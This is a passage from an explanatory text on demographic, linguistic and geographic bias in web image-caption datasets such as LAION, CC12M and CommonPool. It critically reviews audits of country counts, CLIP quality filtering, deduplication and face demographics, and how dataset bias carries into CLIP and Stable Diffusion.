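### Why did Iceland come first?

Nayeem and Rafiei's count for CC12M seems to contradict Basu and colleagues, who put the United States and the United Kingdom at the top. Nayeem and Rafiei put Iceland first with 10.24% of located captions, just ahead of the United States with 9.99%. China and India follow with 7.7% and 7.6%, and the United Kingdom is fifth with 5.9%.

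The most likely explanation is that the German name for Iceland is "Island". Nayeem and Rafiei's program searches captions for 3,413 names of countries, nationalities and cities, with country names in several languages, including German. The program converts everything to lower case before searching, so an English caption about a tropical island would count as a caption about Iceland.

The scoring would make this worse. A country gets 4 points when a caption contains its name, 3 for a nationality and 2 for a city, and the caption is assigned to the country with the most points. For the caption "A lighthouse on Long Island, New York", Iceland would get 4 points for "island" and the United States 2 for "New York", so the caption would be assigned to Iceland.

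Nayeem and Rafiei describe a filter for common words, but only for city names. They don't mention "Island", the German name for Iceland, so this explanation is an inference from their description of the method. Repeated content, which they suggest as a cause, is also possible. The same list put the United States first in the other four datasets, which doesn't obviously fit this explanation, though "island" could have inflated Iceland's share there without putting it first. Anyone with their code could settle the question by removing "island" from the list and rerunning the count.

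Chance is a much weaker explanation. The sample of CC12M must have been small, because it has only two captions for Denmark, while Changpinyo and colleagues found "zanzibar" 1,138 times in the full corpus. In a small sample, Iceland's lead of a quarter of a percentage point over the United States could easily be luck, but luck would not explain why Iceland has a tenth of all located captions.

Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) had a similar problem in *Flickr Africa* when they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for African countries by name. Of the pictures with coordinates found for "Chad", 5.1% were from Chad and 54.6% were from the United States, where Chad is also a man's name.

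Even without Iceland, the two audits wouldn't agree exactly. Nayeem and Rafiei's top three countries account for between 26.8% and 37.6% of located captions, depending on the dataset, well below 48%. Their list has only 294 entries for cities, so it would miss many captions like "Jade Court Motor Lodge, hotel in Hokitika", which names a New Zealand town but not the country. They also counted captions on any subject. For CC12M, Basu and colleagues' ranking is more believable.

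### Is it internet access or money?

Both audits compared the number of captions for each country with economic and social statistics. The comparisons roughly test whether countries are missing from these datasets because their people are offline. The first column of figures below shows correlations, and the second shows how much of the variation between countries each statistic explains by itself, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over five datasets.

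| Statistic | Correlation in Re-LAION (Basu and colleagues) | Variation explained (Nayeem and Rafiei) |
|---|---|---|
| Total GDP | 0.84 | 61% |
| Tourist arrivals | not tested | 35% |
| Number of internet users | 0.34 | not tested |
| Population | 0.26 | 25% |
| GDP per person | 0.22 | 21% |
| Share of people online | not tested | 11% |

A country's total GDP predicts how many captions name it much better than its number of internet users, which is a poor predictor. This suggests that users in different countries don't add captioned pictures at the same rate. The link with GDP makes sense for captions like "Kitchen Countertop Suppliers Calgary" and "Car on Rent in Vadodara with Driver", which are advertisements. Companies put many pictures online to sell things, and larger economies have more companies. A single industry can weaken this link. For houses, the correlation with GDP is only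 0.28, and Europe has 60.8% of the located houses in Re-LAION, perhaps because British estate agents publish so many listings.

The Iceland problem barely affects the GDP result, because Nayeem and Rafiei excluded countries with fewer than a million people from this analysis. They also used logarithms and ranks, which shows that the link doesn't depend only on the United States being first in both GDP and captions. Basu and colleagues don't state which kind of correlation they calculated, so their result could be more sensitive to a few very large countries.

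But these figures can't rule out internet access as a cause. The correlation with internet users may be weak partly because captions in languages other than English were left out. China and India have roughly a third of the world's internet users, and most Chinese users write in Chinese.

The comparison in the last column also puts internet access at a disadvantage. Total GDP is population multiplied by GDP per person, so it is high for populous countries as well as rich ones. The share of people online does not depend on population. Iceland and the United States can have nearly the same share, but they would not be expected to have the same number of captions. It is fairer to compare the share of people online (11%) with GDP per person (21%) than with total GDP (61%).

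GDP and internet access are also hard to separate, since rich countries have better networks, more companies and more visitors. Adding the share of people online to a model that already includes GDP raises the explained variation only from 61.4% to 62.9%. Access may not matter, or it may matter but GDP already captures most of the difference in access between countries.

Finally, a correlation between countries can't show who is missing within them. Suppose Tanzania had as many captions as expected from its GDP, but all of them came from hotels in Zanzibar and offices in Dar es Salaam. The country would look well represented even though fishing villages without a signal were missing. To test the effect of access, researchers could check whether residents publish more pictures with descriptions after a mobile network arrives, compared with residents of similar places still without one. None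 of these audits has such data.

### Who took the picture?

A photo whose caption names Tanzania may have been taken by a Tanzanian or by a visitor. Internet access in Tanzania affects what Tanzanians can publish, but it has little effect on a tourist who uploads holiday photos after returning home to Berlin. Flickr data can help distinguish locals' photos from visitors' because many photos have coordinates and many users state where they live.

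Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) used *REVISE*, a tool for finding bias in image datasets, to examine YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million Flickr items with images from 196 countries. For around 47% of those countries, many of them in developing regions, they estimated that visitors took most of the photos.

Naggita and colleagues studied Africa in more detail. They searched Flickr for the names of 54 African countries and four European countries, each with a population similar to that of one of the African countries. They took 2,000 random pictures from each country in these four pairs and compared each photo's location with the user's stated home. The last column below is calculated from the ratios they report for three of the pairs.

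| Country | Population | Photos with coordinates | Taken by foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 8.3 million | 7,303 | 73% |
| Switzerland | 8.8 million | 129,518 | 41% |
| Central African Republic | 5.6 million | 2,954 | 79% |
| Finland | 5.6 million | 119,901 | 34% |
| Djibouti | 1.0 million | 5,179 | 81% |
| Cyprus | 0.9 million | 77,826 | 34% |

Foreigners took most of the African pictures and a minority of the European ones. The contrast is weaker in the full set of photos, where foreigners took 81% of those from Sierra Leone but also 58% of those from Switzerland. A user's stated home can also be misleading, since a Sierra Leonean who lives in London counts as a foreigner when taking photos on a family visit to Sierra Leone.

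These percentages may not apply to CC12M or LAION. Flickr was most popular around 2012, and people in Sierra Leone who share pictures may prefer Facebook or WhatsApp. But crawlers can't see most of what people post on those services.

The pictures from the two continents were similar in content. About 78% of the African pictures and 79% of the European ones were taken outdoors, and 90% of each group showed public places. Naggita and colleagues suggest this may be because similar people took them. Flickr has few pictures of home life from either continent, and very few from Africa.

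Within Africa, internet access explains the number of photos per country better than it explained which countries the captions name. The number of photos has a correlation of 0.47 with the share of people online and 0.60 with GDP. When Naggita and colleagues added the word "people" to their searches, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.75. They also report p-values of 0.160 and 0.059 for the two GDP correlations, which would mean the link could be due to chance. Those p-values must be misprints, because correlations this strong across 54 countries would give values far below 0.001.

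But residents' internet access can't directly explain photos that foreigners took. Countries with good networks may also have more hotels and airports. The search for Namibia found 63,312 photos taken there, and the search for Nigeria found 20,149 taken there. Nigeria has about 70 times as many people as Namibia, and many more internet users than Namibia has inhabitants, but Namibia has famous dunes and national parks.

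The most photographed places elsewhere also suggest tourism. The town of Victoria Falls accounts for 44% of the photos the search found in Zimbabwe, and Kasane, next to Chobe National Park, accounts for 33% of those in Botswana. Tanzania's most photographed place is Ngorongoro, known for its crater and wildlife, with 17%. A crawler that collected these photos with English captions could raise Tanzania's count without adding any photos taken by Tanzanians.

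## Whom an automatic quality filter excludes

Basu and colleagues profiled the finished Re-LAION and DataComp-1B datasets, so the country shares they report reflect both what the web contains and what the datasets' makers discarded. The makers discarded most of the image-caption pairs they started with, which numbered about 50 billion for LAION-5B and 12.8 billion, from CommonPool, for DataComp-1B. In both cases, they used OpenAI's CLIP for much of the filtering.

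CommonPool is public, so outsiders can run the same filter and see what it removes. Rachel Hong and three colleagues did this for *Who's in and who's out*, using a version of the pool with 12.8 million image-caption pairs. The filter keeps 3.84 million of them.

### A score for every pair

The filter takes CLIP's list of numbers for the image, $u$, and its list for the caption, $v$, and measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

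$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The filter keeps a pair if $s$ is above a threshold. LAION's English set used 0.28. DataComp kept the top 30% of pairs, which meant a threshold of 0.243 with a large version of CLIP and 0.281 with a smaller one.

This example returns to the Tanzanian food blog's photograph of a street cook and a pot of ugali. The scores below are invented to show how the filter can reject an accurate caption.

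| Caption | Score | Kept at 0.243? |
|---|---|---|
| "A mama lishe with a sufuria of ugali" | 0.21 | No |
| "A woman with a pot of ugali" | 0.25 | Yes |
| "A woman with a pot of mashed potatoes" | 0.28 | Yes |

OpenAI gathered CLIP's English training pairs with roughly 500,000 search queries and took at most 20,000 pairs for each, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). If "sufuria" hardly ever appeared in those pairs, training did little to link the word to pictures of pots. Ugali looks a lot like mashed potato, which probably appeared thousands of times in the training data, so a caption that says "mashed potato" gets the best score for a photo of ugali.

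CC3M's label match would also have rejected the first caption. Both methods use an earlier model to assess how well a caption describes its image. CLIP is more flexible, since it could learn from enough examples that a sufuria is a pot. But the label match is easier to inspect, because a researcher can see which words failed to match, while CLIP returns a single number. Under DataComp's rule, a pair must also score higher than 70% of the pool, so a large number of tidy shop captions raises the score that every other pair needs.

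### Mostly a filter for English

CommonPool has no record of who appears in a picture or who wrote its caption, so the auditors had to infer it. They ran language-detection software on 100,000 captions and searched captions for words such as "lesbian" and "Muslim". They used Amazon's Rekognition software to estimate age and gender from faces, and inferred location from the endings of web addresses and the countries hosting the servers. The auditors acknowledge that all of these are rough proxies.

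Language makes the largest difference. English accounts for 35.5% of the captions, and 48% of the English captions pass. No other common language has a pass rate above about 35%, and some are near zero. If the usual 30% of the whole sample passed, filtering raised the English share of the pairs from 35.5% to about 57% and discarded about four in five captions in other languages. This is expected from a model trained on English, but it also changes which images remain. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) found that a simple classifier could tell images with English captions from images with captions in other languages.

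Websites from non-Western countries mostly have lower pass rates than Western ones, but there are exceptions. Among hosting countries with at least 5,000 samples, India, whose websites often use English, has the highest pass rate, 43%, and Japan has the lowest, 10%. Japan is rich and almost everyone there is online, so poverty and lack of access can't explain its low rate. When the auditors looked only at English captions, the gaps between countries shrank and some non-Western regions did well, though many still had low pass rates. Much of the apparent geographic bias is therefore probably a language bias.

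### Captions that mention identity

The filter discarded 52% of English captions overall. For captions with identity words, the share discarded ranged from about 30% to about 70%, depending on the word. It was near the top of that range for "gay", "lesbian", "homosexual" and "transgender", and was 39% for "woman" or "women".

"Christian" and "Latinx" also had among the lowest rates. The low rate for "Christian" is hard to explain by marginalisation alone, at least on the English-language web. One possible explanation is that photographs seldom show a person's religion or sexuality, so CLIP scores them as weaker matches for captions that mention either. The word search also can't distinguish Christians from people named Christian. The auditors dropped "black" and "white" for a similar reason, after finding that the words mostly described clothes.

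Pass rates varied more for combinations of words. Captions that mentioned Asian people passed 60% of the time when they also mentioned women and 48% when they mentioned men. The pattern was reversed for European people, at 68% for women and 73% for men. The largest gap was between "Asian" with "Christian" (17%) and "European" with "Christian" (73%), but it is less reliable because the auditors reported combinations with as few as ten captions.

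They also listed the common words whose pass rates differed most between captions about men and captions about women. "Technology" and "career" passed more often in captions about men, and "queen" and "girl" in captions about women, by 10 to 20 percentage points. The auditors read this as stereotyping. That may be right, but the men's list also includes "Texas" and "comfortable", which are harder to explain as stereotypes, and chance could account for some of the differences. A word needed only 100 captions to qualify, and with 50 for each gender, chance alone often produces a difference of 10 points. Picking the largest differences from a long list makes such flukes more likely.

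### Exclusion amplification

The filter's effect is clearer in the face data. Among images with a single face, Rekognition labelled 4,390 as male and 3,090 as female, so there were 42.1% more men than women before filtering. The pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for men than for women, and after filtering there were 63.9% more men than women. The auditors call this exclusion amplification, meaning that a group already scarce in the raw data also loses a larger share of its pairs.

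A group's new share is its old share multiplied by its pass rate and divided by the overall pass rate. The published figures imply pass rates of about 24.8% for women and 28.6% for men, or 27.0% for both together:

$$41.3\% \times \frac{24.8}{27.0} = 37.9\%$$

So women's share of the labelled faces fell from 41.3% to 37.9%. The drop is modest, but it adds to whatever had already made women scarcer on the web, and any later filter with the same tendency would reduce their share further.

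| Estimated age | Female faces | Kept | Male faces | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 203 | 28% | 105 | 23% |
| 10–19 | 624 | 24% | 379 | 23% |
| 40–49 | 348 | 20% | 799 | 28% |
| 50–59 | 243 | 24% | 737 | 28% |
| 60–69 | 54 | 22% | 290 | 28% |

There is good evidence that the filter excludes older women more often than older men. Between the ages of 40 and 69, it removed 78% of female faces and 72% of male ones, a gap more than three times its standard error. The audit's abstract also reports higher exclusion of younger men, but the evidence for that is much weaker. These "younger men" are boys and teenagers up to 19. When their two age bands are combined, the filter removed 77% of male faces and 75% of female ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

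Race doesn't follow this pattern. The auditors estimated the race of each face by using CLIP to find the closest matches among photographs of 597 people who had stated their own race. By this measure, 66.8% of the faces were White, yet White faces had the second-lowest pass rate. Asian faces had the lowest and Black faces the highest, at 35% for Black men and 29% for Black women. Exclusion amplification occurred here for women and less common languages, but it isn't a general law of CLIP filtering.

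### Good captions or familiar ones?

Images from stock-photo sites passed the filter about 65% of the time, 20 percentage points more than the next-highest category of website. Images from social networks passed about 15% of the time. At these rates, if CommonPool contained a thousand stock photographs of African markets and a thousand pictures that market women had posted on public social media pages, about 650 of the stock photographs and 150 of the women's pictures would pass.

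News sites vary just as much. The filter kept 50% to 80% of the images from the 25 sites with the highest pass rates, and American and British sites fared much better than those of other countries. It kept 0% to 30% of the images from the bottom 25, many of which are non-Western. News sites as a whole fell below the overall average, so the advantage belongs to particular well-known outlets.

Even a perfect filter might produce some of these gaps. Stock agencies need accurate captions because customers search for pictures by text, while someone posting a photograph for friends may write only "finally!!". The auditors measured how often image-caption pairs passed the filter, but did not have people judge whether the rejected captions were accurate. They acknowledge that differences in how websites write alt text could account for some of the results.

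A better test would keep the picture the same and change the caption by one word. If "a lesbian couple cooking dinner" scored lower than "a couple cooking dinner" for a photograph that both describe accurately, the word "lesbian" would be the cause of the lower score. For unfamiliar objects, researchers could ask people from the region to check a few thousand rejected pairs.

### What filtering buys

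Filtering helps because raw web pairs include spam, boilerplate and captions unrelated to the image, and a model trained on them wastes much of its training. CLIP scores are also hard to beat as a way of choosing pairs. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) tried a different statistical measure on DataComp's benchmark, and it did not outperform CLIP scores.

*Who's in and who's out* argues that the benchmarks used to evaluate filters share the filters' preferences. LAION's makers chose their threshold based on how well the resulting model performed, and DataComp scores filters on a suite of tests that mostly measure object classification. A filter can discard images of ugali without lowering its score on a test that contains none. ImageNet, the best-known of these tests, is heavily skewed towards American images.

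An experiment at Google DeepMind supports much of this argument. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained on 5 billion English pairs chosen by CLIP with one trained on 5 billion English pairs chosen without a quality filter. The table shows error rates after each model had processed 30 billion examples, including repeats. Both sets were in English, so language can't explain the difference in error rates. GeoDE is a collection of photographs of everyday objects from six world regions.

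| Test | No quality filter | CLIP filter |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, naming the object | 24.3% | 23.9% |
| COCO, finding the right caption | 37.0% | 34.0% |
| Average of 15 Western-oriented tests | 23.2% | 22.1% |
| GeoDE, naming the object | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| Landmarks, naming the place | 44.2% | 46.4% |
| GeoDE, guessing the country | 68.9% | 78.2% |
| Average of six cultural diversity tests | 49.5% | 55.0% |

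As training went on, the filter helped less on the Western-oriented tests and hurt more on the cultural ones. After 1 billion examples, the filtered model was 3.4 points better on the Western-oriented tests and 0.8 points worse on the cultural ones. After 30 billion, it was 1.1 points better on the Western-oriented tests and 5.5 points worse on the cultural ones. A strict filter may therefore help someone with little computing power more than it would help a large company.

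Most of the filtered model's loss on cultural tests comes from guessing where a picture was taken, and a model can be bad at that and still describe the picture well. It lost only one to two points on naming objects and landmarks. The filtered model also did better on one measure of gender bias. When Wang and colleagues had the models label random images "male" or "female", the unfiltered model's labels were 31 points away from an even split and the filtered model's were 14 points away.

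The researchers also trained their own model to recognise mismatched pairs and used it as a second filter. It did worse than CLIP on the cultural tests, with an average error of 61.8%, so replacing CLIP with another model doesn't necessarily help.

### Removing near-duplicates

Many datasets go through another automatic step that deletes near-duplicate images. SemDeDup, a common method, uses CLIP to represent each image as a point, groups nearby points into clusters, and treats images whose points are very close together as duplicates. From each group of duplicates, it keeps only the image farthest from the centre of the cluster.

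In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed half of LAION-400M this way and trained a CLIP model on the rest. Removing the data barely changed accuracy on standard tests. They then compared how well the model recognised the occupations and roles of people from different groups in the FACET dataset. If a model recognises 80% of the male nurses and 90% of the female ones, the gap between the groups is 10 percentage points.

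Their own method, FairDeDup, changes only which image it keeps from each set of duplicates. The researchers wrote 110 descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. In each cluster, the program tracks which description the images kept so far match least. From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches that description. For example, from twenty similar photographs of doctors, it might keep the one of an older Black woman.

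| Gap between groups, in percentage points | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender, worst category | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Skin tone, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Skin tone, worst category | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older, average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

SemDeDup widened the gender gap and had mixed effects on the gaps for skin tone and age. FairDeDup did better on most measures, but its average gaps for gender and skin tone were still slightly larger than with all the data. The differences in the averages are small, and because only one model was trained on each dataset, some could be due to chance. The worst-category figures are even less reliable, because a category needed only 25 people from each group, and recognising one more person out of 25 changes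 the gap by 4 points.

A direct count gives firmer evidence of a small effect. When Slyman and colleagues removed near-duplicates from FACET's images, the share of people not labelled masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and to 32.3% with FairDeDup. The gap between the two methods persisted over ten runs.

FairDeDup can protect only the groups described in its list, which includes no countries or ways of life. It also depends on CLIP to recognise those groups. If CLIP gives images of two different kinds of Tanzanian fishing boat almost the same embedding, either method will delete one image as a duplicate. Nobody seems to have tested how often that happens.

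### Filters that try to keep variety

A simple remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) suggests this for filters in which a model helps choose its own training data. Such a model tends to pick examples that fit what it has already learned, and the paper counters this by mixing in other data. Keeping the top 30% of each language in CommonPool would leave English at 35.5% of the captions instead of 57%. But an English-trained CLIP can't score Swahili captions reliably, so the Swahili pairs it ranked highest might not be the best.

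Translating captions into English avoids part of that problem. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* used translated captions, and including more pairs originally in other languages improved results on most vision tasks, even some that favour English. A translator may still turn "sufuria" into "pot", which helps the pair pass the filter but loses the local name.

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Meta CLIP 2*, a project led by Meta, that no method existed for curating web pairs in languages other than English. They match captions against long lists of concepts in many languages, without using an earlier model to judge the pairs, and limit how many pairs the most common concepts can contribute. With a limit of 20,000, the number OpenAI used for CLIP, a concept with 2 million pairs would keep 1% of them, and one with 300 would keep them all. CC3M's threshold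 instead cut rare concepts. Meta CLIP 2's method can keep an unusual photograph that CLIP might score poorly, but only if its caption contains something on the list.

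## How LAION's contents carry over into models

A filter affects a model only by determining which image-caption pairs it is trained on. It was hard to measure how closely a model's biases follow those pairs, because LAION has no record of who appears in its pictures. In October 2025, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* provided such a record for an early LAION dataset of about 400 million pairs. Its team automatically labelled almost 200 million people and compared the results with models trained on LAION data.

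### Labelling 200 million people

LAION, like CC3M, provides web addresses instead of images, so the team worked from a copy it had downloaded in September 2022. The copy held 375.7 million image-caption pairs, or 90.7% of the original.

The team detected people with YOLO11, a newer model in the same family as the detector used for PHASE. An annotator checked 200 images and found the detections fully correct in 82.5% of them. In 10%, the detector had boxed something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone. The team then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels don't reliably match human labels below that size. That left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images.

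The team used three image-capable chat models to label the gender of 3 million of the cut-out people as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". They then trained a smaller, faster classifier on 100,000 of these cases, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used it to label everyone.

The race and ethnicity labels came from a similar process with one more condition. The team first searched for captions with words such as "Nigerian" or "Korean". They then added a person from those images to the training set only if all three chat models chose the category the caption suggested. This happened for 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% for "Latino".

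On test images set aside from the same pool, the classifiers were right 97% of the time for gender and 87% for race. These figures overstate accuracy because the agreement rule had already removed most of the hard cases. The team therefore asked two people to label 648 more images. The gender classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes chose a gender where the people answered "unclear". For race, the classifier agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, though agreement was not very high in either case (an average kappa of 0.638 between classifier and human, and 0.654 between the two humans).

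### Who is in LAION-400M

About 42% of the people are men and 35% are women, so men make up 55% excluding the unclear and mixed cases. White people are about 28% of the total, four times as many as the next-largest group, Black people. More than half of the people have no race label, so White people must account for over 56% of those who do.

The team also used its classifiers to label 12.4 million people in CC12M. The mix was similar, with a somewhat larger White share. The human annotations of CC3M also show a White majority, so the datasets are alike in this respect despite their different filters.

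The country counts are harder to interpret. The team searched the captions for country names and adjectives, and China came first with 1.78 million images, ahead of France (1.71 million), the United States (1.67 million) and India (1.59 million). Only 23.7% of the images for China show a person, compared with 36% for the United States and 38% for India. Many of the rest may be product photographs from Chinese suppliers. The search also counts French doors and French bulldogs towards France, and it misses captions that name London but no country, which lowers the count for the United Kingdom, ranked eleventh. Basu and colleagues' method is a better guide to where the pictures come from.

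### Crime words and bad news

The team next selected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in them with the people in the whole corpus. An increase of 100% would mean a group's share was twice as large in the selected images as in the whole corpus.

| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
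| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The list includes "arrest", "suspect" and "terrorist", which appear in captions about victims, police officers and politicians as well as culprits. It also includes "battery", which more often refers to a phone part than to the crime. News photographs of wars probably account for much of the Middle Eastern figure. The race classifier may also raise it, because it was trained on images found by country name. If many of the pictures captioned "Iraq" or "Syria" showed fighters, the classifier could have learned to treat military clothing as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern.

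These objections matter for describing the corpus, but less for its effect on a model. CLIP's training moves the embedding of a man's picture towards that of its caption whether he committed the crime or reported it.

The captions also differ in tone. Excluding captions that a simple word-scoring program rated neutral, 33% were negative for images of men, 21% for images of women and 40% for images of people labelled Middle Eastern. But a program trained to detect hate speech scored women's captions higher than men's, and many of the high-scoring captions were sexual.

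Finally, the team had a chat model describe each person and looked for topics that were unusually common in one group's descriptions. Weapons and the military stood out for Middle Eastern men, markets and fruit for Southeast Asian women, and management and men's health for White men. The topic labels are imprecise. "Java (programming language)" ranked high for Southeast Asians because of the island, and "desserts" for Middle Eastern men is presumably a mistake for "deserts".

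### From captions to a model's bias

To relate the corpus to models, the team used lists of words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". The main comparison has three steps and covers 2,261 words that each appear at least 100 times in LAION-400M.

1. **Measure the data.** For each word, the team found every caption containing it and kept the images that show only women or only men. The bias in the data is the share that show women. If 6,000 such images go with "nurse" and 4,800 show women, the share is 80%.
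2. **Measure the model.** The team took a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and compared the word with a set of pictures of women and a set of pictures of men. The bias for word $c$ is

$$d(c) = \frac{\bar{s}_F(c) - \bar{s}_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $\bar{s}_F$ and $\bar{s}_M$ are the word's average similarities to the women's and men's pictures, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its similarities to all the pictures. If the averages are 0.24 and 0.22 and the standard deviation is 0.02, the word's average similarity to the women's pictures is 1 standard deviation higher than to the men's.

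3. **Fit a line.** Each word becomes a point, with the data's bias on one axis and the model's on the other. The team drew the straight line that best predicts the second from the first and calculated

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (d_c - \hat{d}_c)^2}{\sum_c (d_c - \bar{d})^2}$$

where $\hat{d}_c$ is the line's prediction and $\bar{d}$ is the average over all words. If the line predicts no better than guessing the average every time, $R^2$ is 0. If every point lies on the line, it is 1.

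$R^2$ was 0.71 on test pictures from LAION, and 0.57 and 0.64 on two other sets, one of them PHASE. Eleven other CLIP models showed the same trends.

For Stable Diffusion, the team generated images from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 usable images per word, and counted how many showed women. Two versions gave 0.64 and 0.63. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of the later LAION-5B, so this result relies on the assumption that words and genders are paired similarly in the two corpora.

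### What 60 to 70% means

The team summarises these results as a linear fit predicting 60 to 70% of gender bias. This figure is $R^2$, which measures how well the data predict the differences between words, not how much of the bias comes from the data. If a generator drew women 20 percentage points less often than the training images show them, for every occupation, the line would fit perfectly and $R^2$ would be 1, even though the model itself had caused the drop.

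Many words that appear mostly with women in LAION still produce mostly images of men in Stable Diffusion. In CLIP, words with an even split in the data tend to lean towards men. A high $R^2$ therefore doesn't rule out that a model amplifies the bias it learned.

Several things could explain the remaining 30 to 40%:

- A word can pick up a gender indirectly. If "sailor" often appears with "captain", and "captain" mostly with men, "sailor" may move towards men even where its own images are balanced. The team considers this the most promising explanation to test.
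- The relationship may not be a straight line. Allowing a curve raised $R^2$ by only one to three points, however.
- The training method may strengthen some associations more than others.
- Wrong gender labels and words with several meanings add noise, which usually lowers $R^2$. The true relationship could be closer than the measured one.

The result is also a correlation, because the team didn't change the data and retrain a model. The CLIP models' associations very likely come from the training pairs, since these models learned from LAION alone, but it is uncertain which feature of the pairs matters. Images of female nurses may also come with captions that say "she" or "beautiful", so adding male nurses might shift the model by less than the line predicts. Slyman and colleagues retrained CLIP on altered versions of LAION-400M, but they didn't balance the genders within each occupation.

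The team's results for race were inconclusive, because too few of the captions containing these words accompany images of people who aren't White. The crime-word figures for Black and Middle Eastern people describe the corpus, and this work doesn't establish how strongly models absorb those associations. Even for gender, the fit was weak when the team looked only at 59 crime words. Almost all of them leaned towards men in both the data and CLIP, but how far a word leaned in the data was a poor predictor of how far it leaned in CLIP.

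### Faces in English and in other languages

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, studied only the faces in the later corpus. They drew about a million image addresses from its cleaned re-release, half from the English part and half from the other languages. They were able to download 464,161 images (46%) and checked each against the hash stored in the dataset. A detector found 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels, and two existing programs, FairFace and DeepFace, estimated each person's age, gender and race.

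| | FairFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 57–61% | over 70% |
| Largest age group | 20–29 | 30–39 |
| Women over-represented | below 30 | below 40 |
| Black women | slightly over-represented | under-represented |

Both programs estimated the White share at 50 to 60%. The English and multilingual parts had similar demographics, though the people in the multilingual part were slightly older, slightly more racially diverse and more often male.

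These face counts can't show whether adding languages brings in people from more places, because a racial category is much broader than a country. If photographs of Argentinians replaced photographs of Canadians in a corpus, the classifier might report the same White share. The shares can therefore be similar even though Basu and colleagues found that Spanish captions name South America far more often than English ones do.

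The clearest pattern across both programs is a link between age and gender. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues measured it with a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two traits are unrelated. With FairFace, the score for women aged 20 to 29 was 0.35. For example, if women were 40% of all faces and people in their twenties were 30%, women in their twenties would make up 12% of faces by chance and 30% at most. A score of 0.35 would put their share 35% of the way from 12% to 30%, at 18.3%.

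*Facial Demography Analysis of the LAION Dataset* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, also reported too few women over 30 and too few infants who aren't White. Its 500,000 English addresses and 37,000 faces appear to be the English half of the 2026 audit, so it doesn't independently confirm the audit's findings. The shortage of older women is consistent with the CLIP filter's higher rate of removing them from CommonPool.

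### When the classifier is wrong

The smaller part has more than 37,000 faces, so sampling error is at most about half a percentage point. But FairFace's and DeepFace's estimates of the share of men differ by roughly ten points on the same faces, and a larger sample wouldn't remove that difference.

On its own benchmark, FairFace identifies race correctly for 93.7% of White people and 75.4% of others. It identifies gender correctly 94% of the time, but age group only 60%. DeepFace identifies race correctly 68% of the time. Such errors distort the counts of small groups most. In a sample with 6,000 White people and 200 Middle Eastern people, a program that labels 5% of the White people as Middle Eastern adds 300 people to the smaller group, more than doubling it. FairFace and DeepFace rank the smaller groups differently by size, with FairFace labeling more people as Middle Eastern and DeepFace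 labeling more as Asian.

Gender errors can also depend on race. *DataComp* (2023) reports that models trained on its web data labelled 20.7% of Black men, 19.3% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men as women. Those models were trained on images with blurred faces, and neither LAION audit used them, but similar errors could distort a count. If a corpus has 100 Black men and 50 Black women, and a classifier labels 20 of the men as women, the count becomes 80 men and 70 women, and most of the gap disappears.

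Errors of this size would not eliminate the large White majority. The finding on Black women is much less certain because the two programs give opposite results.

### Do larger corpora reduce bias?

More data could help by adding pictures of people a smaller dataset misses, or it could just repeat the same proportions. Most of the evidence comes from comparing LAION-400M with LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B.

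*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared samples of captions from two LAION releases and found more hateful text in the larger one. The Mozilla Foundation, where lead researcher Abeba Birhane was a fellow, puts the increase at nearly 12%. LAION lowered its CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 between the releases, so looser filtering may explain part of the increase.

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 CLIP models on 597 portraits of people who had stated their own race and all wore the same grey T-shirt. Each model had to choose among eight labels, including "human being", "animal" and "criminal". In the large models, increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion image-caption pairs raised the probability of "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller models, the same increase lowered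 it by 20% and 47%, respectively.

Using self-reported race removes one source of error, but the result for large models comes from few training runs. Only three of the 14 models were large, and two of those were successive snapshots of the same run. The model with more data had also trained for longer. Birhane and colleagues warn that other labels, such as a synonym for "human being", could easily reverse the findings.

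Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, ran a similar comparison with two sizes of model and two sets of test images. They write that every measure of bias got worse with the larger corpus, LAION-2B, but their table shows more bias in 14 of 24 comparisons and less in the other 10. For the larger model on one test set, racial gaps in crime labels roughly doubled, from 2.18 to 4.64, while gender gaps on the same images fell from 3.10 to 1.24.

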